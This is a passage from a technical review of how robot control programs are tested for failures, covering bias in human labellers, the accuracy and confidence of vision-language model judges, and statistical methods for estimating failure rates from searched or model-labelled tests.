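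None of these protocols shows how large the bias would have been without blinding. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* says that robot evaluation is susceptible to experimenter bias but doesn't measure it. Atreya and colleagues say they haven't tested how well their method withstands evaluators who deliberately give misleading answers. A tester could measure the effect of expectations by having two groups label the same recordings and showing the surrogate's predictions to only one of them.

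The expert shouldn't know the predicted failure probability, which acquisition rule chose the test, what other experts said, or whether the run came before or after a repair. Hiding the control program's name matters less because a failure search often involves only one program. The cup's speed can't be hidden because the expert can see it. An expert who is convinced that speed causes failures may judge fast runs more harshly, and the surrogate will then learn that bias along with the robot's faults.

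Knowing how a run ended can also influence the label, as may have happened with the task difficulty ratings in *RoboColosseum*. Robots completed 30.7% of the tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4, and 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. The evaluators apparently gave these ratings along with their verdicts on the runs. Someone who has just watched two robots fail may consider the task harder, so hindsight could explain part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues allow for rating errors by using the ratings only as a starting estimate of difficulty, which their model can revise from the results of the runs. But if the ratings already reflect those results, the model counts the same evidence twice.

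In the cup example, the expert has to decide whether a movement could easily have caused harm, and seeing a spill at the end can make them more likely to say yes. To test for this bias, the tester could show some experts the whole recording and others a version that stops just before the outcome. If the second group calls far fewer of the runs that ended in a spill dangerous, the first group's labels probably reflect luck as well as how carefully the robot moved.

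### Setting up the scene

Bias can enter before the robot moves. Yakefu and colleagues had three kinds of tester run two tasks on real robots. Experienced testers had collected the training data and tried to reproduce its range of object positions. Newcomers had only the written instructions. The developers of the control programs tried to get the best results they could.

The developers got higher success rates than the newcomers because they watched where the robot succeeded and placed the box in similar positions for later runs, while making the placement look random. The newcomers' results varied more because they happened to place the box in favourable positions on some runs and unfavourable ones on others. These differences could arise even if every run was labelled correctly.

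To control where the objects were placed, the researchers overlaid a reference photograph on the live camera image and had the tester move the objects until the two matched. In their experience, this gave more stable results than relying on experienced testers. To compare programs, they also propose that the tester arrange the scene before the software randomly picks which program to run, so the tester can't favour either one.

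In a failure search, the person who sets up the scenario often hopes for a particular result. If they want a failure, they may put the cup slightly nearer the table's edge than x specifies. The surrogate is then fitted to a failure recorded at the wrong position. The tester should measure the cup's position from the camera image after placing it and enter that value in x instead of the intended one. It also helps to decide whether a test is valid before the robot moves, where possible, so that no one can discard a test because its result is embarrassing. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* excluded five blocks of tests before scoring because their layouts couldn't be reproduced reliably.

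### Choosing what to vary

An expert also influences the search by choosing which numbers go into x and the range each can take. If nobody thinks to vary how full the cup is, the search may run hundreds of tests with half-full cups and never find that the arm spills from a full one. A list of failure modes can narrow the explanations in the same way.

In their NASA poster, *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino warn that common ways of speeding up tests "introduce 'expert' bias and jeopardize independent testing". If the engineers who built the arm also decide where to look for its faults, they will probably miss the same faults in testing that they missed in design. But Lipkis and Agogino also say that random sampling can be inefficient, intractable and misleading. If each run takes two minutes and one in ten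 thousand fails, an expert would have to watch for about 333 hours, on average, to see one failure. If one in ten fails, it would take 20 minutes. So testers need guidance on where to look when failures are rare, but hardly need it when they are common.

Lipkis and Agogino propose learning from the system itself which conditions lead to failure, then sampling from those conditions and weighting each failure by how likely it is in real use. The weights correct for testing some scenarios too often, but they can't correct for a scenario that had no chance of being tested. People still decide which parts of the environment the software may change, so the method reduces the expert's influence without removing it.

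Asking more people is another remedy. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks, and the resulting ranking of control programs was more accurate than one from a fixed set of 17 tasks. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, because the reference ranking came from the same tasks the evaluators had chosen. Free choice also has limits, since *RoboColosseum* asks evaluators for feasible tasks and so will miss any they wrongly consider impossible.

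For the cup, a nurse and a technician could each list the conditions that might matter, without consulting each other. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many conditions both missed. If the nurse lists ten conditions, the technician lists eight, and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they have named 14 different conditions, so about six are missing. The calculation assumes that the two think independently and that all conditions are equally easy to think of. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the true number is probably higher.

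### A checking protocol

No single check covers all these biases, but a few simple checks can be combined. The last column of the table shows why each check is not enough on its own.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats: earlier recordings return unannounced | A change in one expert's standard | A standard that was wrong from the start |
| Fixed reference runs: every expert grades the same few recordings in every session | Differences in strictness between experts, or before and after a repair | Mistakes that all the experts make |
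| Random scenarios, mixed in without saying so | Failures in regions the search avoids | Failures caused by something nobody varies |
| Blinded order: a second expert labels all recordings, shuffled and without predictions | Effects of the search's progress or predictions on the first expert | Expectations that come from the video itself |
| Physical inspection of some accepted runs | Faults the camera hid | Faults that leave no trace |

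Suppose an expert labels 40 new runs in four sessions of ten. Two runs in each session use random scenarios. The expert also grades four reference runs per session, and each of the last three sessions adds four hidden repeats. This makes 68 recordings instead of 40 and adds about 56 minutes of viewing. Labelling everything in shuffled order takes the second expert another 80 minutes.

Hidden repeats are most useful near the failure boundary. If the expert's speed limit has moved from 0.8 to 0.89, only labels for runs between those speeds will change, so repeating runs at 0.3 won't reveal the shift. The tester should repeat equal numbers of accepted and careless runs, because an accepted run can only change to careless and vice versa. Random slips should then change about as many labels in each direction.

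An exact McNemar test, which *Mulligan* uses to compare control programs, shows whether the imbalance could be due to chance. If six labels change from careless to acceptable and none change back, the p-value is 0.03. If four change and none change back, it is 0.125. Twelve repeats, six of them careless, will therefore confirm only a very large drift. If the imbalance is smaller, the tester should still check the second expert's labels. If the first expert was stricter than the second in the early runs and more lenient in the late ones, the first expert's standard has probably drifted.

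The reference runs can also help prevent drift if the tester shows them at the start of a session and then reveals grades agreed in advance. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in later blocks without feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* also found lasting effects of this kind in judgements of skin lesions. The reference runs should therefore contain the same mix of acceptable and careless runs every time, or the runs themselves will shift the expert's standard. The tester also has to record the expert's grades before revealing the agreed ones, and replace the runs now and then because experts will start to remember them.

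If the checks reveal a drift, the tester can still use the labels by giving each session its own limit in the surrogate, just as each expert can have one. The reference runs and hidden repeats make it possible to estimate these limits because they appear in more than one session. Without such recordings, it would be hard to tell a more lenient expert from an easier set of scenarios.

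## Vision and language models in place of the human expert

An expert's standard can shift from one session to the next, and checking for this takes extra viewing time. A model judge is a language or vision-language model that labels runs in place of a person, and it is given the same written instructions for every recording. In the expert-guided search by Parashar and colleagues, the expert could be a language model. A model judge is useful only if its labels usually match those of a person who knows the task.

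### From video to verdict

Software for a model judge takes still frames from a recording and sends them to the model in order, with the robot's instruction and a written criterion. The model returns a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Saurabh and colleagues built such a judge, VISOR, and tested it on recordings of simulated robot arms. They used one prompt to name the task, such as "Pick up the orange", and ask whether the run succeeded or failed. They used another to ask for a grade of high, medium or low, based on the criteria that two engineers had used to grade the same recordings for Valle and colleagues. They left example videos out of the prompts because examples raised the input from about 7,000 to 64,000 tokens, the small units of text and image that a model processes, and made each verdict too expensive.

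When the model was given no examples, each verdict cost about $0.03 and took about seven seconds. A thousand recordings would cost about $30 and take about two hours, even if processed one at a time. An expert who spends two minutes on each recording would need 33 hours. Saurabh and colleagues consider a person faster and more reliable for a handful of videos. The savings matter most in very large studies. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to label 6,779 attempts by AI agents to control simulated robots. At two minutes per attempt, a person would have needed about 226 hours.

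Model judges are also repeatable. Saurabh and colleagues ran every test ten times and got nearly the same results each time. But repeating a test reveals only random errors, so it won't show that a model misreads a video the same way every time. When Gemini graded how well the arms had picked up an object, its accuracy was 22% in all ten runs.

### VISOR's accuracy

Saurabh and colleagues first tried six models on a few videos. The four open-source models classified every run as successful, so the researchers continued with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. The main test used 1,032 videos of four tasks, with equal numbers of successful and failed runs for each task.

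In the table below, precision is the share of the runs passed by the model that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the model passed. The last column can be calculated from the other two because successes and failures were equally common.

| Task | Videos | Model | Precision | Recall | Failed runs that the model passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 396 | GPT-4.1 | 0.775 | 0.541 | 16% |
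| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.609 | 0.836 | 54% |
| Move it near another | 282 | GPT-4.1 | 0.844 | 0.251 | 5% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.561 | 0.730 | 57% |
| Put it in a container | 132 | GPT-4.1 | 0.980 | 0.739 | 2% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 0.651 | 18% |
| Put it on another | 222 | GPT-4.1 | 0.959 | 0.746 | 3% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.674 | 0.869 | 42% |

The two models tended to make opposite errors. Over all four tasks, GPT-4.1 rejected 47% of the successful runs, while Gemini accepted 48% of the failed ones. GPT-4.1 was right on about 72% of the videos and Gemini on about 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

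Saurabh and colleagues found three recurring situations in which the models judged a failed run successful. The arm had almost put the object in place, had handled the wrong object (for example, by putting a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can), or had made the right sort of movement without completing part of the task. Gemini made these errors more often than GPT-4.1, especially when the task was to pick up an object or move it near another.

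If a judge's labels went straight into the surrogate, a judge like GPT-4.1 would add many false failures, and one like Gemini would miss real ones. Errors that depended on the scene would be especially harmful. For example, if the judge can't tell two similar cans apart, the surrogate will learn that scenes with both cans are safe, and more labels from the same judge will only make the surrogate more confident in that mistake.

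The models were less accurate at grading quality. The three grades were equally common among the selected successful runs, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. GPT-4.1 matched the engineers' grades 48% of the time when the arm put one object on another, 39% of the time in both the container and pick-up tasks, and 19% of the time when the arm moved one object near another. Gemini's figures ranged from 21% to 30%. Some of these results may be below a third because a model could not give a run the right grade if it had wrongly judged the run a failure.

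Saurabh and colleagues argue that the grades were often close even when they were wrong. They measured this with a distance from 0 to 5, which counts the steps between the two labels on the scale failure, low, medium, high, and adds two points for a wrong pass or fail. GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.84 and 1.86, depending on the task, and Gemini averaged between 1.79 and 2.51. But a judge that called every run a low-quality success would average 2.0 on a set with this balance, and Gemini did worse than that on three of the four tasks.

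The models often missed hesitation, vibration, unstable grips and light collisions. They also tended to judge by the final scene and overlook what happened before it, and they graded runs too highly when the arm dropped or hit the object near the end. An expert is supposed to catch these faults when an automatic check misses them. A model with the same weaknesses would probably accept the cup with a finger in the water.

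### Confidence that does not track errors

A judge that is often wrong could still be useful if its confidence showed which verdicts to doubt. Saurabh and colleagues therefore recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this probability averaged 97.9% to 99.4% for GPT-4.1, depending on the task, and at least 99.99% for Gemini on every task. Yet when the arm had to move one object near another, about 40% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 42% of Gemini's were wrong.

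The order of the confidence scores was only slightly more informative than their size. The rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the size of its error ranged from −0.02 to 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.05 to 0.31 for Gemini. Several of these correlations are statistically significant, but with thousands of verdicts even a very weak correlation can be.

This probability measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the other after processing the frames. If the model mistakes the Coca-Cola can for a Pepsi can, it can assign a high probability to "success" when the correct answer is "failure".

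### How newer judges check their labels

Two papers from November 2026 used much newer models, and their labels are probably better than VISOR's. However, the checks they describe don't measure agreement with an expert.

Wang and colleagues used a program to decide whether each attempt passed, and then used models to find where the failed attempts went wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol divided each task into stages, such as opening the fridge and putting the tomato inside. The label for each failed attempt names at most one stage. If something irreversible happened, such as the robot falling over, this is usually the stage where it happened. Otherwise, it is the stage of the first mistake the agent did not correct. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of these labels from replay videos and logs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rest.

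Claude Sonnet 5.5 also reviewed every file, with up to two rounds of corrections. People checked earlier versions by hand and added the errors they found to the prompts as worked examples, each with the wrong label, the right label and the rule. The models then wrote all the labels again, so the hand checks improved the prompts but didn't measure the error rate of the final labels. A second model can catch many errors, but it will miss an error if it misreads the video in the same way as the first model.

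Wang and colleagues acknowledge limits on what the labels can support. Without the simulator's internal data, a model often cannot distinguish an error in judging an object's position from a badly executed movement. In 47% of the failures they analysed, the stated cause is no more specific than "control". The two models also left the cause blank at different rates, so the researchers advise against using the causes to compare agents. GPT-6.1 Sol's labels may also be biased in favour of GPT-6 Astra, one of the agents it labelled, because the two belong to the same model family.

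In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label the training data for a program that warns of failures while the robot is still moving. Gemini first processed the whole video of a failed run, chose one of ten failure modes and estimated when the failure began. It then used a slowed clip around that moment to narrow the time to a single frame. In a third pass, it described what the robot was doing in each three-second window. The labels cost about one cent per failed run.

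To test how much their results depended on the failure times, the researchers moved each failure time one or two seconds later and scored the warnings again. On their largest simulated benchmark, their method kept its rank among the warning methods. On the real robot, where their method led by about one point, a one-second shift put another method ahead. The test could not show whether Gemini had labelled the failure modes correctly, for example whether it had recorded a failed grasp when the arm had gone for the wrong object. The warning program also learned from Gemini's labels and was scored against them, so it could reproduce Gemini's mistakes and still get a good score.

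A tester who wants to use a newer model should therefore compare it with the expert on their own task. The expert could label 50 recordings, which takes 100 minutes, without seeing the model's labels. If the two agree on 46, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 81% to 98%. About half of the recordings should be failures, because the tester needs to know both how often the model passes a bad run and how often it rejects a good one. Even then, if the model passes two of 25 failed runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 26%. The tester can turn disagreements into worked examples for the prompt, as Wang and colleagues did, but then needs fresh recordings to test the new prompt.

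### Models that write the check

A model can also write a check that a program then applies to every run. *MANGO* (2026) describes a system that does this for simulated robots. The system takes an instruction and a list of the simulator's functions, such as one that tests whether one object is inside another. It then divides the task into steps and attaches a condition to each. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the robot may open the fridge and pick up the bottle in either order, but it must then put the bottle inside before closing the door.

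The usual check covers only where everything ends up. In some runs, an arm dropped an object beside a cabinet door and then pushed it inside by closing the door, and these runs passed. A check of each step should reject them, because the object was not inside before the door began to close.

One model proposes a step or condition, others look for particular defects, and another accepts the proposal or sends it back with corrections. In one example, the proposed condition for picking up an object tested only its height. A reviewing model flagged that the object might have been knocked upwards without the robot holding it. A completed check in the paper requires the object to be raised and in contact with the gripper. This is better, but an object balanced on top of the gripper would still pass without being grasped. The researchers acknowledge that errors can survive this process.

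They tested the generated checks on 340 runs of 34 tasks, 136 of them successful, and marked the first failed step in each failed run by hand. These detected about as many failures as the benchmarks' hand-written checks and located the failed step accurately.

Such a check has the advantages of any formula, and an engineer can read it once instead of reviewing a thousand verdicts. But it can use only what the simulator measures. It could confirm that the arm picked up the cup, carried it across the table and set it down, in that order. No simulator function measures carelessness, so the expert would still have to judge whether the arm carried the cup carelessly.

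### Naming failures from logs

Models can also sort failures that have already happened. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* starts from recordings in which the moment of failure is known. The software keeps the frame at that moment and adds earlier and later frames only when they differ enough from the last one kept, so that a long video fits into the input of a vision-language model. That model describes the scene and suggests a cause. A language model then groups the suggested causes several times, using a differently worded prompt each time, and merges the lists of failure modes into one. It assigns each recording to the modes that fit and sets aside recordings that fit none. An expert should look at those first because they may show a new kind of failure.

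The researchers compared the suggested causes with experts' explanations of failures in kitchen tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations matched the experts' for 76% of 100 simulated failures and 57% of 30 real ones. The researchers used another language model to judge whether two explanations meant the same thing, so these figures include its errors. Agreement was lower with frames taken at fixed intervals, at most 69% in simulation and 43% on the real robot.

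If a model's explanations are wrong a quarter of the time, they are a poor guide to fixing any one failure. A list of common failure modes can tolerate more errors, provided they are scattered. If the model is wrong about 25 of 100 failures in 25 unrelated ways, the largest groups in the list will still be the right ones. If it wrongly attributes all 25 to lighting, the list will include a large group of failures that lighting didn't cause.

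Engineers can use the list to decide which training data to collect, or to tell a monitoring program which kinds of failure to watch for while the robot runs. The researchers report measurable safety benefits from both uses. Extra training data of any kind may reduce failures, so engineers should compare the targeted data with the same amount of data collected without the list to find out how much the targeting helps.

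### Dividing the work

VISOR's error rates allow a rough comparison of ways to combine models and people. Suppose that 1,000 runs include 100 failures, that the mix of tasks is the same as in VISOR's test, and that people correctly judge every run they watch. The figures in the table are rounded.

| Arrangement | Runs people watch | Failures missed | Good runs labelled as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
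| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 8 | 420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 48 | 190 |
| People watch every run GPT-4.1 rejects | 510 | 8 | 0 |
| People watch every run Gemini rejects | 240 | 48 | 0 |
| People watch runs on which the two models disagree | 470 | 4 | 90 |
| People watch runs on which Gemini is less than 90% confident | 2 at most | 46 to 48 | 190 |

Screening with GPT-4.1 would save people about half of the viewing and still find 92 of the 100 failures. Gemini would save more time but miss nearly half of the failures. A strict judge is therefore the better screen for a failure search, provided someone has time to watch what it rejects.

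People should also watch a random share of the runs that the model passes. This shows how well the model screens runs, though it won't recover many missed failures. People would find about three failures among 50 randomly chosen runs that Gemini had passed, which would be a clear warning, and about one among 50 that GPT-4.1 had passed. The tester can later use the same sample to correct an estimate of how often the robot fails.

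Saurabh and colleagues suggest letting several models vote but have not tested it. With only two models, a vote can't settle a disagreement, so in the table people review those runs. The figure of four missed failures is based on the assumption that the models err independently within each task. That is optimistic, because both models are likely to pass a failed run in which the object ends up almost in place. If Gemini also passed every failed run that GPT-4.1 passed, the pair would miss eight failures, as many as GPT-4.1 alone. A third model would allow a majority vote, but it would help little if it made the same mistakes.

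Sending only the uncertain cases to people would accomplish almost nothing with VISOR's confidence scores. Gemini's average confidence was so high that at most two runs in 1,000 could fall below 90%, while roughly 240 of the 1,000 verdicts would be wrong. Sending the least confident tenth instead would give people 100 runs to watch. Where confidence is almost unrelated to error, those runs would contain about as many mistakes as 100 picked at random, but they would not show how often the model is wrong overall, as a random sample would.

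Newer models may report their uncertainty more accurately. The tester can use the 50 recordings the expert has labelled to check whether the model was less confident on the runs it got wrong. Until that is clear, the random share is the safer choice.

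## Estimating how often failures occur

When Moss and colleagues searched for failures of their runway detector, 57% of the tests failed, but they estimate that the detector would fail in only 0.58% of cases in use. The test figure is higher because the search targeted scenarios that were likely to fail. To estimate the failure rate in use from such tests, the tester has to correct for this selection. If people or model judges label the results, the tester also has to correct for labelling errors, which can outnumber the actual failures.

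### Importance sampling

Suppose the search draws scenarios from a distribution q(x), while p(x) describes how often they occur in use. Importance sampling weights each result by the ratio of the two:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i$$

Here yᵢ is 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise. If the search tests a scenario ten times as often as it occurs in use, each run of that scenario gets a weight of one tenth.

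For the cup, suppose 2% of real trips are faster than 0.8. The tester runs 20 tests above that speed and 20 below it, with speeds within each range in the same proportions as in real use. Each fast run then has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each slow run has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If the expert calls all the fast runs careless and accepts all the slow ones, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.04/40 = 2%, although half the tests failed.

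If the expert wrongly calls one of the slow runs careless, the estimate rises by 1.96/40, to 6.9%. A wrong label on a fast run would change it by only 0.1 percentage points, so it makes sense to recheck the failures with the largest weights first.

The formula requires a known q(x), and a rule that always picks the highest-scoring scenario doesn't provide one. Moss and colleagues therefore also describe versions of exploration and boundary refinement that draw scenarios at random, giving higher-scoring scenarios a higher probability. The software stores these probabilities and uses them to calculate the weights.

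Weights become very large where q(x) is much smaller than p(x). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) limits them by drawing a share α of the tests from the region where a surrogate predicts failure and the rest from p(x). Since q(x) is then at least (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α = 0.5.

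They tested this on a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. The surrogate's failure region missed some of the failures, so they set α to only 0.15. After a million simulated flights, they bounded the failure rate at 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain random sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%.

Their bound is of little use with a few dozen expert labels because it includes a term proportional to the largest possible weight and roughly inversely proportional to the number of tests. For 40 tests, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, that term alone is 44%. By comparison, 40 runs drawn at random from p(x) with no failures would show that the rate is below 7.2% at the same confidence.

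### Two ways to use a surrogate

Moss and colleagues calculate the failure rate from the surrogate's predictions instead of the test results. They lay a 500 by 500 grid over the glide slope angles and distances, and use p(x) to represent how likely each combination is to occur. The failure rate is the sum of p(x) over the points where the surrogate predicts a failure probability of at least one half, divided by the sum over all points. Under p(x), the angle is centred on three degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and short distances are more common than long ones.

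The estimate settled after just over 400 of the 999 tests. Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the same method came within 1% of the true value after 999 tests.

With this approach, any error in the surrogate's map carries over to the estimated failure rate. After the cup's first two labels, the logit construction put the failure boundary at 0.5. If all speeds were equally common, that boundary would give a failure rate of 50%, but the expert's actual limit of 0.8 implies 20%. A finer grid would not correct this error. For systems that can pass and fail in the same scenario, Moss and colleagues weight the actual test results instead.

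BAMS, a method developed by researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, uses the surrogate only to choose tests. It was one of the competing methods in the 2026 experiments by Parashar and colleagues. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) tried it on 44,911 recorded driving segments, each with 32 simulated continuations. They scored each segment by its time-to-collision and set the threshold so that 1% of segments counted as failures.

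BAMS first fits a Gaussian process, using as much computation as 50 full evaluations would take. Part of that computation goes towards a quicker score based on only five continuations. BAMS chooses each new test to reduce the average uncertainty, across all segments, about whether a segment fails, so it favours uncertain segments that resemble many others. The software then draws about 2,250 segments for full evaluation, strongly favouring those with a high predicted failure probability, and weights the results.

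This final sample contained 51% of all failures, compared with 5% for random sampling. Its estimate of the failure rate had a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues report that the estimate's variance was about 15 times smaller than with random sampling. However, their random baseline seems to have given segments unequal, random chances of selection, which makes the baseline estimate noisier. With equal chances, the baseline's standard error would have been about 0.21 points, so the final sample's variance was probably only about five times smaller.

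The final estimate uses real evaluations with known selection probabilities, so unlike a rate calculated from the surrogate, it is unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong. A poor surrogate does make it less precise. But an expert who spent two minutes on each of the 2,250 segments would need 75 hours. Sinha and colleagues also say that the method depends on a real-valued score, which limits its use with pass-or-fail labels.

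### When false alarms outnumber failures

All these calculations assume correct labels. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of runs drawn from p(x). The judge, whether a person or a model, misses 10% of failures and wrongly objects to 3% of good runs. The observed failure rate is then

$$0.01\times0.90 + 0.99\times0.03 = 0.0387$$

or nearly four times the true rate. About 77% of the runs labelled as failures are false alarms. Error rates of this size are realistic. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a model judge whose two error rates averaged 4.8% on new recordings of one type of robot.

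If the tester knows the error rates, the true rate follows from simple algebra. Let r be the true failure rate, o the observed one, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

$$o = r(1-m) + (1-r)f = f + r(1-f-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{o-f}{1-f-m}$$

With the numbers above, r = (0.0387 − 0.03)/0.87 = 0.01, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
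|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 3% (correct) | 1.0% |
| 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 4% | −0.2% |

The miss rate matters much less. Assuming 20% instead of 10% changes the result only from 1.0% to 1.1%. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes many good runs whose correct labels are known. With 100 such runs, its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, more than the failure rate itself. Reducing that to 0.2 points would take about 7,300.

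Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By their formula, about four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate on only 32 people without HIV. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the correction often produces negative rates, and criticise using it as if the error rates were known exactly.

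A weak judge makes the problem worse, because the correction divides by 1 − f − m. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result becomes unstable when this divisor is small. In VISOR's test, the divisor was about 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would shift the corrected rate by about three points.

Removing the false alarms is usually better than subtracting an estimate of them. In the example, the judge would label about 39 of 1,000 runs as failures, and a careful expert could review those in under 80 minutes. If the expert spotted every false alarm, the observed rate would fall to 0.9%. The remaining error would come from missed failures, and a rough estimate of the miss rate is enough to correct for those.

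### Correcting model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects the failure rate without estimating the two error rates separately. A model judge labels all N recordings, and an expert labels a random sample of n. The estimate is the model's failure rate plus the average difference between the expert's labels y and the model's labels ŷ in the sample:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j)$$

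Suppose a model with the error rates above labels 10,000 recordings and flags 387 as failures. An expert watches 200 random recordings and finds two failures, while the model flagged eight of the 200. The estimated failure rate is 3.87% + (2 − 8)/200 = 0.87%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method. In every application it presents, the confidence interval based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

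This removes the bias, but the estimate may be less precise than one from the expert's labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the variance. In this example, the variance is three times that of an estimate from the expert's 200 labels alone, even with unlimited model labels. The expert and the model disagree on about 3% of recordings, while only 1% are failures, so the differences between their labels vary more than the expert's labels do.

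A tuned version multiplies the model's labels by the factor that minimises the variance, which is about 0.23 here. This reduces the variance to 80% of that of the expert-only estimate, as would adding about 50 expert labels. The standard error is still 0.63 percentage points for a failure rate of 1%.

Model judges help more when failures are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to use a fixed number of human labels. The tester can estimate the failure rate directly from them, or use them to measure a model judge's error rates and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to an unlimited number of model labels. By the paper's formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad runs makes the second method more precise only if it is at least about 85% accurate when half the runs fail, and over 99% accurate when only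 1% fail.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference to estimate a real robot arm's average score, from 0 to 1, at picking up and placing various objects. They used simulated runs in place of model labels. For one control program, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 real trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Without simulation, this would have taken at least a quarter more real trials. In another experiment, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help.

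### Human labels from a search

Prediction-powered inference requires the expert's sample to be random and to come from the same population as the other recordings. Labels from a failure search don't meet this condition. If half the runs in the expert's sample were failures, the model would miss 10% of the failures and raise false alarms on 3% of the other runs. The average difference between the expert's labels and the model's would be +3.5 percentage points instead of about −2.9, and the estimated failure rate would be 7.4% for a robot that fails 1% of the time.

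Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased in this situation, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets. The rates probably differ in a failure search, because many of the chosen runs lie near the failure boundary, where people and models make more mistakes.

*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) adapts prediction-powered inference to samples that are deliberately uneven. The tester records the probability π that each recording had of going to the expert, and divides the difference between the two labels by it:

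$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{expert's sample}}\frac{y_j-\hat y_j}{\pi_j}\right]$$

For example, the expert could watch all 387 recordings that the model flagged and a random 387 of the other 9,613. The flagged recordings have π = 1 and the others have π = 0.04, so each failure found in the random group counts as about 25. The standard error for the failure rate among the 10,000 recordings would be about 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for 774 recordings chosen entirely at random. This seems the best use of an expert's time when failures are rare, though 774 recordings still take about 26 hours to watch.

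Newer methods choose these probabilities automatically. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose among several models with different costs and accuracies. They send recordings to a person more often when the models' predictions leave more uncertainty, and prove that the estimate is unbiased. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) lets the model be updated as new labels arrive. Badithela and colleagues leave this kind of active sampling for robot trials on hardware to future work.

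### What breaks the estimate

Even with perfect labels, a wrong p(x) gives a wrong failure rate. Suppose the cup's speeds in use follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5, and 30 recorded trips have a standard deviation of 0.146, so an estimated 2% of trips exceed 0.8. But 30 trips are compatible with true standard deviations from about 0.116 to 0.196, which imply failure rates from 0.5% to 6.3%. Logging more real trips would narrow this range, but running more robot tests would not. With the new trips, the tester can recalculate the weights without repeating any runs. Moss and colleagues say that their estimate depends largely on the chosen p(x), and suggest learning it from flight data.

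A failure region that the search never samples contributes nothing to the estimate or its standard error. If the arm also shook at speeds below 0.1, and 1% of trips were that slow, the true failure rate would be 3%, but the estimate would still be 2% if the search never tested those speeds. Drawing some tests from p(x) helps, but 40 such tests would have a 67% chance of missing the region. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an introduction to Dietrich and colleagues' method, adds that any such bound depends on how well the simulator or test setup reflects the real system.

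If the expert's standard shifts, the estimated failure rate changes even if the robot doesn't. If the expert's speed limit rose from 0.8 to 0.89 during the study, the share of trips they would call careless would fall from 2% to about 0.4%. Error rates measured in the first session would not correct this, because by the end the expert would accept about four fifths of the runs they originally considered careless. Prediction-powered inference would not correct it either, because it treats the expert's labels as true. Having the expert grade reference runs in every session can reveal such a shift. The tester can then ask the expert to relabel the affected recordings by the original standard before calculating the rate.
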